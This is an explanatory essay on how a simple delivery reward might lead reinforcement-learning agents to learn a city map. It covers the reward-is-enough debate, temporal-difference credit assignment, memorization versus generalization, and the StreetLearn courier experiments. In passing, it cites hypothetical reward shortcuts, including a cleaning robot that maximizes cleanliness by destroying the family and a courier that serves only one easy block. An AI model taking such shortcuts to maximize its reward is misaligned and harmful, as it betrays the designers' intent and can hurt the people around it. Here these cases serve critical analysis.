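# General abilities from simple goals: how delivery agents could come to know a city

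## The idea that a simple goal can produce many abilities

In reinforcement learning, a computer program called an agent acts and receives a numerical reward, and training makes rewarded behavior more likely. The reward usually measures something simple, such as the score in a video game or the distance a walking robot has covered. The agent may also develop abilities that the reward does not measure, because they help it get the reward.

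An agent that delivers parcels in a city might earn one point for each parcel it hands over at the right address and nothing for anything else. Knowing the streets would raise its score because it would spend less time lost, and judging traffic would help it avoid jams that delay deliveries. Avoiding accidents would also raise its score, since an accident that takes the van off the road for an afternoon prevents every delivery it would have made in that time. The reward contains no separate penalty for hurting anyone, so an accident matters to the score only through the lost deliveries. If the agent can predict that a drawbridge will open at noon, it can make the stops across the river first. Each of these abilities would be an *instrumental competence*, which is an ability that earns no reward in itself and that an agent learns because it helps to obtain reward.

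This thought experiment resembles examples in other work. Tegmark (2017), in *Friendly AI*, describes a robot in a computer game whose only goal is to save as many sheep as possible from a wolf. The robot has a reason to avoid bombs, because it can't save any more sheep if it runs into one. It also has a reason to explore, because it may find a shorter path to the pasture. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, in its section *Prototypical Applications*, uses a delivery robot to introduce students to agent design. The designer gives that robot prior knowledge, perhaps including a map, but it still has to learn such things as how slippery a shiny floor is and when a particular person will want coffee. The agent in the thought experiment gets no map, and the question is whether deliveries alone could lead it to make one.

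### What the agent observes, does and earns

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) divides a reinforcement learning problem into an agent, which makes decisions, and an environment, which responds to them. At each time step the agent receives an observation and chooses an action. For the delivery agent, the observation might be a camera image and the address on the next parcel, and the action might be to turn left, drive on or wait. The agent is only the decision-maker, so the environment includes the van, its cameras and its brakes as well as the city. At each step the agent also receives a reward, a single number that here is 1 when it hands over a parcel and 0 otherwise.

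The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns what the agent has observed into its next action. It can use the whole history of observations, not just the latest image. This matters in a city, where street corners can look alike and the agent may have to remember how it got to one. An *episode* is a stretch of experience with a beginning and an end, such as one working shift, after which the environment resets.

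The agent's objective is to collect as much reward as possible over time, and there is more than one way to add reward up. A common way is discounting, which makes a reward count for less the later it comes. Heess, TB and colleagues (2017), in *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*, use a discounted sum of this form:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose a step lasts one minute and $\gamma$ is 0.99. A delivery 20 minutes away then counts for about 0.82 of a point, and one 40 minutes away for about 0.67, so the quicker route is better even though the parcel earns the same point either way. The quicker route is also better if the rewards are simply added up over a shift, because it leaves time for more parcels.

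A *value function* is an estimate of the total future reward expected from a given situation, or $V(s) = \mathbb{E}[R_t \mid s_t = s]$. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of the field, who co-wrote *Reward is enough*, explains it through chess in AIhub's interview *What is AI?* (2021). A chess program gets no reward until the game ends, but its value function rises and falls with its prospects during the game. Similarly, a good value function for the delivery agent would rise when the van turned into the right street, minutes before the agent earned any points.

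Two kinds of knowledge come up repeatedly in research on such agents. An *internal map* is information about a place's layout that an agent holds in its memory or network weights and can use to choose routes. *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, illustrates the idea with Alice and Beth, who have each moved to a new town. Alice memorizes separate routes to the hardware store, the grocery store and her office. Beth studies a map until she knows it. Alice may be faster on the routes she memorized, but Beth can drive somewhere new without directions. A *world model* is knowledge that lets an agent predict what will happen after each possible action. It can cover more than layout, such as how far the van will slide if it brakes on wet cobbles.

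Beth's method is worth the trouble only in some towns. If every parcel went from one depot to one door, Alice's method would be better and a map would not increase the reward. A *rich environment* is one where the places, tasks, events or other agents vary so much that no single fixed routine earns high reward everywhere. Researchers disagree about how common such environments are. McGill University's course slides *Reward is Enough* count the natural world as rich enough, but not most of the environments that researchers train agents in.

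### Useful, learned, carried over

Three claims are easy to confuse but need separate evidence: that a map would help this agent, that the agent will have a map, and that it will be able to find its way anywhere.

An ability is *useful* if some policy with it earns more reward than any policy without it. This depends on the reward and the environment, so we can sometimes establish it with pencil and paper before training an agent.

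Even when an ability would be useful, whether training finds it depends on the learning algorithm, the network and the amount of experience. An agent that starts by driving at random through a large city might never complete a delivery, and it would then have no reward to learn from, however useful a map would have been. Silver and colleagues treat this question separately from their main hypothesis. They conjecture that powerful learning agents in complex environments will in practice develop sophisticated abilities, but they don't guarantee how much experience this takes, and they accept that one can construct environments in which learning fails. Sutton made the same distinction in the AIhub interview, saying that reward is enough "for the problem" but not for the solution.

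Whether the ability will *carry over* to new tasks is a separate question. Silver and colleagues treat generalization as something that happens within one complex environment. A fruit-eating animal, for example, may meet a new tree every day and must apply what it learned from earlier ones. A courier that finds an address it has never visited, in a city it knows, generalizes in this sense. The case is different if the same agent must start collecting glass bottles for a new reward. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, argue that an agent which has only ever observed one reward signal has no basis for adapting when that signal changes a great deal. This seems right about the value function, which estimates one particular reward, but less clearly right about an internal map. The streets are the same for bottles as for parcels, and Beth could use her map to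 avoid rush-hour traffic as well as to find the grocery store. Carry-over may therefore depend on how the agent stored what it learned, which can't be determined from its delivery score alone.

### The reward-is-enough hypothesis

*Reward is enough* contains the best-known statement of the general idea, the hypothesis that intelligence and its associated abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation ..." by an agent in an environment.

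The paper's first example is a squirrel whose reward is satiation. To keep hunger low, the squirrel has to recognize good nuts, handle them, plan where to cache them, and remember the places. It does better if it can also bluff other squirrels about where the nuts are. The second example is a kitchen robot whose reward measures cleanliness, perhaps judged by a person who looks in from time to time. The robot has to tell clean utensils from dirty ones and remember where they are. It would also do better if it could predict messes from conversation and encourage young children to make fewer. The delivery agent is a thought experiment of the same kind, in which the simple goal is to deliver parcels.

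Silver and colleagues hypothesize that abilities arise implicitly under many different rewards, including unpromising ones. This is stronger than the trivial claim that a designer who wants an agent to recognize objects can reward it for recognizing them. They imagine an agent that receives one point for each round pebble it collects. Such an agent might gain from understanding tides, from persuading people to help it, and eventually from building a corporation that collects pebbles. The hypothesis also differs from Sutton's older *reward hypothesis*, which *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling and colleagues, 2022) examines. Sutton's hypothesis concerns whether reward can express every goal and purpose, while the newer one takes a single reward as given and concerns the abilities that follow from pursuing it.

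Silver and colleagues also argue that an agent would have to learn this knowledge. An early human might have grown up among polar bears in the Arctic or among lions in Africa, and no agent can hold all the knowledge that every possible life would require. What it knows must therefore depend on its own experience. A courier that could start work in any city in the world is in a similar position.

The paper relies on evidence from AlphaZero, a program that learned to play Go with a reward of 0 until the end of the game and then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. It found new opening sequences and learned to play safe when ahead, though it received no separate reward for either. The same method produced different abilities in chess.

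Silver and colleagues write that behavior which maximizes cleanliness "must" yield all the abilities on the kitchen robot's list. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, replies that it need not, because a robot could also maximize cleanliness by destroying the utensils, the pets and the family. The example is extreme, but the point is a good one. High reward requires an ability only if there is no easier way to get the same reward, and the designer may have overlooked an easier way. The delivery agent has a less extreme version of this problem. If it can choose its own parcels, and one large apartment block beside the depot receives plenty of them, it may do best to serve only that block and never learn the rest of the city.

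Vamplew and colleagues reject the hypothesis for other reasons, mainly that an intelligent agent has to balance several conflicting objectives, which a single number represents badly. They accept that one number can be enough for knowledge and learning, but not for perception, where an agent has to weigh the effort of gathering information against the harm of a mistake.

### The circularity objection

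Roitblat (2021), in the TechTalks article *Building artificial intelligence*, calls the hypothesis "entirely circular". Silver and colleagues describe intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, measure success at goals by reward, and then explain intelligence by the maximization of reward. Roitblat compares this to the candidate doctor in Molière who explains that opium causes sleep because it has a sleep-inducing virtue. One can always find, after the fact, some reward that a behavior might have served, but this doesn't help predict the behavior.

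Roitblat also borrows an example from the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin, who criticized colleagues for explaining every feature of an organism as an adaptation. St. Mark's in Venice has decorated spandrels, the roughly triangular spaces where two arches meet. These spaces are a by-product of building with arches, though they look as if the architect made them for the decoration. An ability in a trained agent could likewise be a by-product of the network's design rather than a response to the reward.

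The objection has some force against the hypothesis in its general form. Sutton says in the AIhub interview that anything with a general computational ability to maximize reward is intelligent "almost by definition", and if reward maximization and intelligence are linked by definition, the link cannot also be a discovery. The objection also applies to the squirrel example, because the squirrel's reward is a supposition. Silver and colleagues themselves suggest survival time, pain and reproductive success as alternatives to satiation. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) makes the related complaint that rewards placed inside the agent can explain observations but are not testable.

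The delivery agent avoids this problem because its designer specifies the reward before training starts. Researchers can therefore predict which ability an environment will produce, then test the prediction. Suppose they train agents on deliveries to addresses all over a city, with different streets closed each morning, and afterwards close a street that had stayed open throughout training. The prediction is that these agents will have acquired an internal map and will take a sensible detour. If they have memorized routes instead, they should get stuck at the barrier or wander. Agents whose parcels all went to one door along one open road should have no map to fall back on. Either prediction could turn out to be false, so the claim being tested is not circular.

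Heess and colleagues ran an early experiment on this idea, using walking instead of driving. They expected varied surroundings to produce complex behavior under a simple reward. They trained simulated bodies on obstacle courses that changed in every episode and rewarded them mainly for forward speed. A two-legged walker learned to jump over gaps, crouch under platforms and clear hurdles nearly as tall as itself, although no part of the reward was specific to jumping or crouching. The reward also penalized effort and, for this walker, certain postures. The nearest equivalent for streets is *Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map* by Mirowski, Grimes and colleagues (2018), in which agents learned to reach destinations in real cities through Google Street View images.

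Experiments like these answer the charge of circularity, but not another of Roitblat's points, that reward can only select among the alternatives an agent already has. A mouse thrown into a cave does not learn to fly and use sonar like a bat. AlphaZero started with the rules of the game and a method for searching through possible moves. Heess and colleagues gave their walkers measurements of the ground ahead and a network with separate parts for the body and the terrain, which learned much faster than a plain network. A delivery agent depends on its designers in the same way. If its network has no memory that lasts from one street to the next, it cannot learn a new city's layout as it drives, however much reward that knowledge would bring.

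## How a delivery reward becomes a reason to learn the city

The delivery agent earns its point at the customer's door, but the choice that mattered most may have come twenty minutes earlier, when the van took one bridge rather than another. Training has to connect the reward to that choice before the reward can affect it. This is the *credit assignment problem*, which *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) describes as learning how an action influences an outcome from a finite amount of experience. A standard method is *temporal-difference learning*, which corrects the value of each place using the value of the next place.

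### Value spreads back from the door

Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, give the simplest version in the chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning*. After each step, the agent changes its estimate like this:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,]$$

Here $s$ is the junction the van has just left, $s'$ is the one it has reached, $r$ is any reward it received on the way, and $\gamma$ is the discount. The step size $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves. The quantity in brackets is the *temporal-difference error*, the gap between the old estimate and a better one that uses one more step of driving.

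Suppose a street has four junctions, A, B, C and D, with the customer's door just past D. The van always drives straight along it. Let $\gamma$ be 0.9 and $\alpha$ be 0.5, and let every estimate start at 0. On the first trip the estimates at A, B and C don't change, because the reward there and the estimate at the next junction are both 0. At D the van reaches the door, and the estimate becomes 0 + 0.5 × (1 + 0 − 0) = 0.5. On the second trip the estimate at C becomes 0 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0) = 0.225, because the estimate at D is no longer 0. The estimate at D then rises to 0.75.

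| After trip | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.750 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.101 | 0.450 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.046 | 0.253 | 0.619 | 0.938 |
| 10 | 0.604 | 0.766 | 0.890 | 0.999 |
| Limit | 0.729 | 0.810 | 0.900 | 1.000 |

Suppose the road forks at B, and the left road reaches C in one step while the right road takes three. Once the estimates have settled, turning left is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and turning right is worth 0.9³ × 0.9, or about 0.66. An agent that picks the larger number turns left, although nobody rewarded it for a turn. Many algorithms store a value for each turn at each junction, so the agent can compare turns without knowing where they lead.

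The table gives each junction its own estimate, but a neural network has to identify the junction from camera images. If it can't distinguish B from a similar corner that leads away from the customer, both corners get the same estimate, between the two correct ones, and more driving won't fix it. Features that separate the two corners reduce the error, so a point earned at the customer's door can train the network to recognize a street corner.

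### When the door is hundreds of steps away

In the table, value moves back only one junction per trip, and it arrives in tiny amounts. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) prove in *RUDDER* that without discounting, the first update to reach a place $i$ steps before the last one has size $\alpha^{i+1}$ times the reward. On a street of 40 junctions with $\alpha$ at 0.5, the first junction's first update is less than a trillionth of a point. If the street is fixed, later updates grow quickly, and the first junction reaches half its final value after about 80 trips. The paper's stronger claim, that the number of updates grows exponentially with the delay, applies to agents that travel along random sequences of places. Exploration and traffic could make a courier's routes random in this way.

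The discount factor $\gamma$ also has to change. At 0.9, a point earned 200 steps from now is worth less than a billionth of a point earned now. At 0.999, it is worth about 0.82 of a point, but the values of neighboring junctions on the route then differ by only a tenth of a percent, so a small error in estimating them can send the van the wrong way.

Such errors do build up. Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, tested this on a row of 256 to 4,096 states with two possible actions in each. The right action moved the agent forward, and the wrong one sent it back to the start. The training data covered the whole row evenly, so a failure to explore could not explain the errors. They compared one-step updates with 64-step updates, which add up the actual rewards over 64 steps before relying on an estimate. Both had similar temporal-difference errors, but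 the one-step method had much larger errors in its value estimates, and these grew with distance from the goal. This can happen because each estimate learns from the next one, so neighboring estimates can agree closely while both are wrong. Larger networks helped little.

The agent could instead wait until the end of each trip and learn from what actually happened, which is called a *Monte Carlo* method. This avoids learning from wrong estimates, but luck on a single trip can distort the new estimate. In an example from Sutton and Barto, a driver leaving the highway expects to be home in 15 minutes but takes 23 because of a slow truck. A step size of one half raises the estimate by four minutes. Sutton and Barto say this is probably too large a change, since the truck was probably just bad luck.

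Travel time varies more by chance on longer trips. Suppose the wait at each junction's traffic light varies independently, with a standard deviation of 20 seconds. The total wait has a standard deviation of 40 seconds over 4 junctions and 400 seconds over 400 junctions. If a better first turn saves 30 seconds, the agent needs about 2 trips to reduce the uncertainty in its average time to 30 seconds in the first case, and about 180 in the second. Until then, a wrong turn followed by a run of green lights can look like a good decision.

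*RUDDER* addresses the delay between actions and reward by training a second network to predict the final reward from everything that has happened so far on a trip. The agent receives credit at the steps where the prediction changes. If crossing a bridge raises the predicted chance of a delivery from 0.6 to 0.9, the agent immediately receives a reward of 0.3 for crossing. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that redistributing the reward this way leaves the best policy unchanged. For a courier, the method would work only as well as the second network had learned which events matter to a delivery, so some knowledge of the city would make the rest easier to learn.

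### Routes or a map

The values in the table are for one door, and each new destination needs its own set. An agent could keep a separate record for each one, as Alice did, or work out each route from a map of which streets connect, as Beth did.

A map of Manhattan takes far less space to store than a table of every turn. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) represents Manhattan as a graph of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 street links, built to study models of taxi routes. A table with the next turn for every ordered pair of intersections needs 4,580 × 4,579 entries, or about 21 million, which is about 2,130 times the number of links.

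Most couriers need only a small part of that table. If every trip starts at one depot and takes 40 turns, about the average in the shortest-route data for those taxi models, a list of memorized routes is shorter than the map for up to 246 routes (246 × 40 = 9,840 turns). If the agent may start anywhere, each destination needs an entry at all 4,579 other intersections. Two destinations take 9,158 entries and three take 13,737, so the map is shorter for three or more destinations.

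This count treats all entries as the same size. With eight compass directions, a turn takes 3 bits, while a link takes about 15 because it has to identify the intersection at the other end as well as the direction. Counting bits instead of entries moves the first threshold from 246 routes to about 1,200 and the second from the third destination to the eleventh, but the full table is still more than 400 times the size of the map.

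A more serious problem with the single-depot figure is that it stores every route separately, even though routes from the same depot share their early streets. The agent could store, for each intersection, only the last link on the best route to it, and trace any route backward from the customer. That takes 4,579 links for the whole city, less than half the map. A record of routes from one depot stored this way is always shorter than the map. The map has an advantage when trips start in different places or when streets close, because the record of best routes doesn't contain the alternatives.

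The agent also needs a way to search the map, because a list of links doesn't tell it which turn to take next. One method starts at the customer, marks every intersection one link away, then every intersection one link from those, and continues until it reaches the van. The search spreads backward from the customer as the values in the table did, but the agent does it by calculation instead of by driving. Searching takes time for each new order, whereas a memorized route only has to be looked up.

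It is hard to train a network to predict the result of the search directly when the goal is far away. Park and colleagues point out that the best first move can then depend on the layout of the entire space. On simulated robot tasks, they often got better results by having one network choose an intermediate goal and another choose the actions to reach it. A courier might similarly choose a bridge first, and then the streets that lead to it.

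The better argument for a map may be that it requires less experience than the table, rather than less storage. A 40-turn delivery passes about 40 intersections, so it can fill about 40 entries for that customer's address. At that rate, filling the whole table takes more than half a million deliveries, even if none repeats an entry, while the van could in principle drive every link in about 250. An agent could learn more from each trip by also treating every intersection it passes as a destination, but reusing parts of routes in this way is already a step toward building a map.

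### What networks store

A network of ordinary size could memorize every route in Manhattan, so lack of space would not force it to learn a map. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained language models on random strings, which contain nothing to learn except the strings themselves, and found that the models could hold about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, the smaller of the taxi-route models, with 89.3 million parameters, could hold about 320 million bits. The complete next-turn table for Manhattan takes up about 63 million.

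Morris and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary text memorized until their capacity was full and then began to learn general patterns. But a large network may go beyond memorizing a small city even with capacity to spare. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, found small networks that generalized at once although they had plenty of room to memorize. The task was division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock face. They trained the networks on half of all possible problems and tested them on the other half. They also measured how long the same networks took to memorize an equal amount of random data. Roughly speaking, a network generalized immediately if it could learn the rule faster than it could memorize that data. Otherwise, it memorized first and generalized later, a delay known as *grokking*.

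In these experiments, memorizing slowed sharply as the data took up more of the network's capacity. By Song and Ye's fitted formula, memorizing the data takes about 37 passes through it when it fills a tenth of the capacity, and about 3,100 when it fills half. If the same holds for a courier, adding routes could favor learning a map over memorizing routes long before the network is full, and a larger network would be more likely to memorize first.

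*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) connects the two explanations. It studies networks that work out a task from examples in their input, and finds two thresholds as the training tasks become more varied. The first depends on speed, because variety slows memorization, while the general solution forms at about the same pace however varied the tasks are. The second probably depends on capacity, because beyond it the network can no longer encode all the separate tasks.

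Variety may also make a learner worse at the tasks it trains on. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) divided a fixed amount of training data among 24 to 192 tasks. Using more tasks improved performance on unseen ones. It also made a learner with fixed features less accurate on the training tasks, while for one that learned its own features, the main effect was the improvement on unseen tasks. A courier with varied orders might similarly be a little worse on any one route than a courier who specializes in it.

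A network that generalizes early in training can still memorize later. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, kept moving closer to the memorizing solution as training continued, even when the tasks were varied enough to make them generalize. In *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), image generators generalized first and began to memorize after a delay roughly proportional to the size of the training set. An agent that drives the same set of orders for long enough might therefore come to rely less on a map of the city and more on memorized routes.

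Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment closest to a street map, in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*. They trained networks to name the neighbors of each point in a graph. A plain list of links would have been enough for this task, but the networks arranged the points in something like a layout, with points on the same path close together even if they had never appeared together in training. In the main test, many equally long paths spread out from one center, and the network had to name the first point on the path to a given end. It had seen each link of the test paths but never a whole test path. On graphs of up to 50,000 points, it reached accuracies as high as 100 percent.

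The usual explanations do not account for this. The layout appeared even when the researchers trained the networks only on single links, so practice at finding paths did not cause it. The same networks could store the links as a plain list when the researchers froze the part that holds the layout. On small graphs, the list formed in about two training steps and the layout in about a hundred. The layout also saves little space, since the list is at most twice as large for sparse graphs like the one in the main test. Manhattan is sparse too, with just over two links per intersection. A layout like this would help an agent search for a route in a way that a list of links does not, because the agent could favor the turn that brings it closer to the customer.

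It is uncertain how far this carries over to a courier. Noroozizadeh and colleagues gave every point a name, and on the large graphs it was important to train on each link in both directions, which a city of one-way streets would not provide. Their networks, like the others in this group of experiments, learned from a fixed set of examples, whereas a reinforcement learning agent produces its own examples by driving. If it settles early on a few familiar streets, its experience will lack variety even in a varied city.

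Still, the calculation and the experiments lead to the same prediction. A fixed round of 30 stops, with 40 turns between each stop and the next, contains only 1,200 turns, so it should reward memorizing the route. Orders between addresses all over the city should reward learning a map, because new pairs of addresses keep appearing while the same links recur. An agent that serves many addresses from one depot should fall between the two. It could do well with a branching set of routes but get lost the first time it had to take a parcel from one customer to another.

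## Learning to find the way from delivery rewards

In 2018, Mirowski and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind trained agents to make one delivery after another in Google Street View without a map, a task they called the *courier task*. This early work used small networks and coarse images, but it is still the closest experiment to the delivery example because most later projects give the robot a route.

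### The courier task

Street View consists of panoramic photographs, each linked to its neighbors along the street. The researchers used regions of New York, London and Paris with between 7,000 and 65,500 panoramas each, about 10 meters apart and covering up to 5 kilometers. The region around New York University has 17,227 panoramas and 17,987 links. With barely more than one link per panorama, most panoramas must lie partway along a street, where the agent can only go on or turn back.

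At each step the agent receives a color image of 84 by 84 pixels, covering 60 degrees of the view. Most street signs would be illegible at that size. The agent never receives its position. It has five actions: turn left or right by 22.5 or 67.5 degrees, or move forward to the next panorama.

The destination arrives as a list of numbers, one for each of 644 landmarks that the researchers picked by hand across the three cities. The number for landmark $i$ is

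$$g_i = \frac{e^{-0.002\,d_i}}{\sum_k e^{-0.002\,d_k}}$$

where $d_i$ is the distance in meters from the destination to that landmark. A landmark 100 meters from the destination gets about six times the weight of one a kilometer away, and very distant landmarks get almost none. Like a street address, this code identifies a place without giving directions to it, and it stays the same as the agent moves.

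The agent completes a delivery when it comes within 100 meters of the destination, about one city block. It then gets another random destination, and so on until 1,000 steps have passed. The reward is proportional to the length of the shortest route from the place where the agent received the order, so it is larger for more distant destinations, but detours don't increase it. Since each trip starts where the last one ended, the agent needs routes between places all over the region. According to the calculation in the previous section, this kind of work should favor a map over memorized routes.

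The photographs never change, so there is no traffic to judge and nothing to hit. The task tests way-finding alone.

### Separate networks for general skill and local knowledge

A courier learns some things that are useful everywhere, such as how to follow a street, and others that are useful in only one place, such as what stands on a particular corner. Mirowski and colleagues built this distinction into the agent. A vision network turns each image into 256 numbers. A *goal network* receives these numbers along with the destination code and passes 64 numbers to a *policy network*, which chooses the action. The goal network and the policy network each update a memory at every step. In the version for a single city, the policy network also receives the vision network's output directly, but only the goal network receives the destination. The researchers hoped that the goal network would store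 the local knowledge and turn an absolute destination into a relative direction, such as ahead and to the left.

To check this, they trained *probes*, small models that predict a given fact from a network's internal activity. The probes could recover the agent's position from the goal network, though noisily. The probes' estimates of the direction to the destination were wrong by about 60 degrees on average, compared with 90 degrees for guessing. The goal network therefore contained some information about direction, but the probes could not recover the direction accurately.

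The agents learned the task in all three cities. On one run in London, the agent crossed a bridge to reach its first destination and then went straight on to the second. In tests from 100 starting points, the number of steps to a destination grew linearly with the straight-line distance, as expected if the agent was heading for the destination instead of searching for it. An agent trained without the destination code learned to run in widening circles and scored poorly, so good exploration can't explain the results.

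*The StreetLearn Environment and Dataset* (Mirowski, Banki-Horvath and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up, compares such agents with a planner that computes the shortest route from the full street graph. Agents trained on a single region earned 85 to 97 percent of the planner's reward in three parts of Manhattan, and 63 and 88 percent in two parts of Pittsburgh. In a third part of Pittsburgh, South Shore, they earned almost nothing.

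### Help beyond the delivery reward

The failure in South Shore probably came from the *curriculum*, the sequence of increasingly hard deliveries that the agents trained on. At first, every destination lay within 500 meters of the agent. The limit then grew until it covered the whole region, 3.5 kilometers in the smaller New York areas and 5 kilometers in London and Paris. New agents can learn more from short trips because the discount factor is 0.99 per step, so a delivery 400 steps away counts for less than 2% of its reward.

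But the curriculum measures distance in a straight line, and South Shore has a steep hill beside a river. A destination across the river, 500 meters from the hilltop, can be kilometers away by road. Many of the supposedly easy deliveries there were therefore hard, and Mirowski and colleagues presume this is why the agents never got started learning.

The agents also began to earn reward before they arrived. Within 200 meters of the destination, each new panorama that brought the agent closer earned it a fraction of the delivery reward, rising from nothing at 200 meters to the full amount at 100. An agent that heads straight there, 10 meters at a time, earns 0.1 of the delivery reward, then 0.2, and so on up to 0.9. These early rewards add up to 4.5 times the delivery reward. Training capped each reward at 1, which would change that ratio, but the agents clearly learned from much more than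 the delivery itself. The published scores count only completed deliveries.

In one Manhattan region, Mirowski and colleagues varied how far from the destination early rewards began. They also scattered small rewards, called coins, around the streets to encourage exploration. Starting the early rewards farther out helped a great deal because it made the problem much easier, but coins did not help. The researchers still preferred a curriculum with a small zone of early reward, because with a large zone an agent might learn to follow the rising rewards instead of learning to read the destination code. Every agent in this comparison received some early reward, so the results don't show whether the curriculum would have been enough without it.

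The third kind of help was *heading prediction*. During training, the agent had to predict which of 16 compass directions it was facing, and the training process corrected it using the right answer. Agents could learn to navigate without this exercise, but they scored lower. With it, a simpler agent that had no separate goal network did as well as the full agent, so the separate network seems to have contributed little within one city.

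### Addresses the agent had never served

An agent could earn high reward on familiar destinations without having a map. In principle, it could learn the right turn for each combination of a panorama and a destination square separately. The region around New York University fits into a grid of 1,225 squares, each 100 meters wide, so there are at most about 21 million such combinations. A billion steps of training, or a million episodes, would cover each one about 47 times on average.

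Mirowski and colleagues therefore *held out* a quarter of the possible destinations from training, in squares spread across the region. The agents could drive through these squares on the way to somewhere else, but they never received an order for an address inside one. After a billion steps, the researchers stopped the training and tested the agents with orders only for held-out addresses.

| Width of excluded squares | Reward in training | Reward on excluded destinations | Missed destinations | Steps to get halfway |
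|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 0.25 km | 655 | 567 | 11% | 229 |
| about 0.5 km | 637 | 293 | 20% | 184 |
| about 1 km | 623 | 164 | 38% | 243 |

The test with the smallest squares is fairly easy, because the center of such a square is only about 125 meters from the nearest permitted destination and a delivery counts from 100 meters away. With the largest squares, the agent earned about a quarter of its training reward. But it took only slightly longer to cover the first half of the trip than with the smallest squares, so it seems to have set off in roughly the right direction and got lost near the end.

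The researchers attribute this to the destination code. A large excluded square can contain several landmarks, and addresses close to those landmarks have codes unlike any the agent interpreted in training. The 2019 follow-up, which gave the destination as a latitude and a longitude, supports this explanation. Its agents missed none of the excluded destinations in the half-kilometer squares and 2 percent in the one-kilometer squares. Their rewards were 724 and 605, against 719 for an agent that had trained with every destination. The regions may have differed between the two experiments, so the comparison isn't exact, but the improvement is large. It suggests that the earlier agents had learned enough about the streets they drove through but had difficulty connecting an unfamiliar address with a familiar street.

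This is good evidence that a courier can serve new addresses in a city it knows, but weaker evidence that it has an internal map. Latitude and longitude vary smoothly, so an agent might reach a new address by blending what it would do for the permitted addresses on either side. Closing a street would be a better test, but Mirowski and colleagues note that their environment doesn't let them alter the street layout freely.

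### A new part of the city

Because the goal network was separate, Mirowski and colleagues could move trained agents to a new area by replacing only that network. They trained agents on two, three or four regions of Manhattan, froze the vision and policy networks, and trained a new goal network for the area around Wall Street. Agents that had trained on more regions did better after the move. With four regions, the transferred agent did about as well as one trained on all the regions together, including Wall Street, and slightly worse than one trained on Wall Street alone. The direct link from the vision network to the policy network, which had helped in a single city, made transfer worse. The researchers suspect that removing it forces the shared networks to learn something more general.

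The 2019 results are less impressive. After training on two regions of Manhattan and two of Pittsburgh, the transferred agent earned 541 on Wall Street, while an agent that had trained there from the start earned 782. Training in Pittsburgh may simply have prepared the agent less well for lower Manhattan than training in other parts of Manhattan would have.

All of these agents had to learn Wall Street through further training, which changed the weights of the goal network. A human courier can remember a street after driving down it once. *A Critical Investigation of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation* (Dhiman, Banerjee and colleagues, 2018) tested whether agents could do something similar in mazes.

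Their agent was a simplified version of one that Mirowski and others had built for mazes a year earlier. It had 1,200 steps to reach a goal worth 10 points as many times as it could, with a few smaller rewards scattered around the maze. Each time it reached the goal, it started again in the same maze with the goal in the same place. An agent that remembers what it has seen should find the goal faster after the first time. Dhiman and colleagues divided the time of the first search by the average time of the later ones. If the first search takes 300 steps and the later ones average 150, the ratio is 2. A ratio near 1 means the agent gained nothing from its earlier exploration.

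When the agent was trained and tested in a single maze, with the goal in a new place each episode, the ratio was generally above 1, although the agent's routes were longer than necessary. When it trained on 1,000 mazes, the ratio fell to about 1, even in mazes from the training set. In 100 new mazes, the researchers again found no measurable sign that the agent used what it had seen. They also built two very simple mazes, each with two routes to the goal. The agent took the shorter route 50.4 percent of the time in one and 42.6 percent in the other, which is no better than chance.

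This is a problem for the idea that varied surroundings are enough to produce a map. With 1,000 mazes, memorizing any one was of little use, and remembering the current one would have helped within a single episode. The agent seems to have learned a decent general way of searching instead. Its reward rose when the number of training mazes went from 10 to 100, then stayed level up to 1,000. But this result comes from one design and the training methods of 2018. Later agents, including some without vision, did learn to use their memory of new buildings.

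### Delivery robots in 2025 and 2026

Sidewalk delivery robots are now a commercial product. The food-delivery company Deliveroo planned to launch Coco's robots in London's Canary Wharf in October 2026 and then in five other parts of England (Browning, 2026, *Deliveroo signs exclusive UK robot deal with Coco Robotics*). The robots are meant for short trips, while human riders take the longer ones.

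Research on such robots has mostly moved away from the courier task. Web maps already contain the street plan, so engineers have little reason to make a robot discover it. They concentrate on getting the robot safely along a given route. In *From Seeing to Experiencing* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2025), for instance, the robot only has to reach the next waypoint, a nearby point on a route from a planner or GPS. The researchers first *pretrained* a network by teaching it to imitate 100 hours of recorded navigation, then improved it with reinforcement learning in simulated streets.

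In test scenes with obstacles, the pretrained network succeeded 42 percent of the time, and reinforcement learning raised this to 57 percent. Reinforcement learning without pretraining reached 2 percent. On a real wheeled robot, the full method succeeded in 51 percent of trials and pretraining alone in 32 percent. The reward was complex, covering progress toward the waypoint, arrival, collisions, keeping to the middle of the sidewalk, behaving considerately around people and moving smoothly. Because this reward directly encourages the robot to steer around obstacles such as trash bins, that ability is not an instrumental competence in the sense used here.

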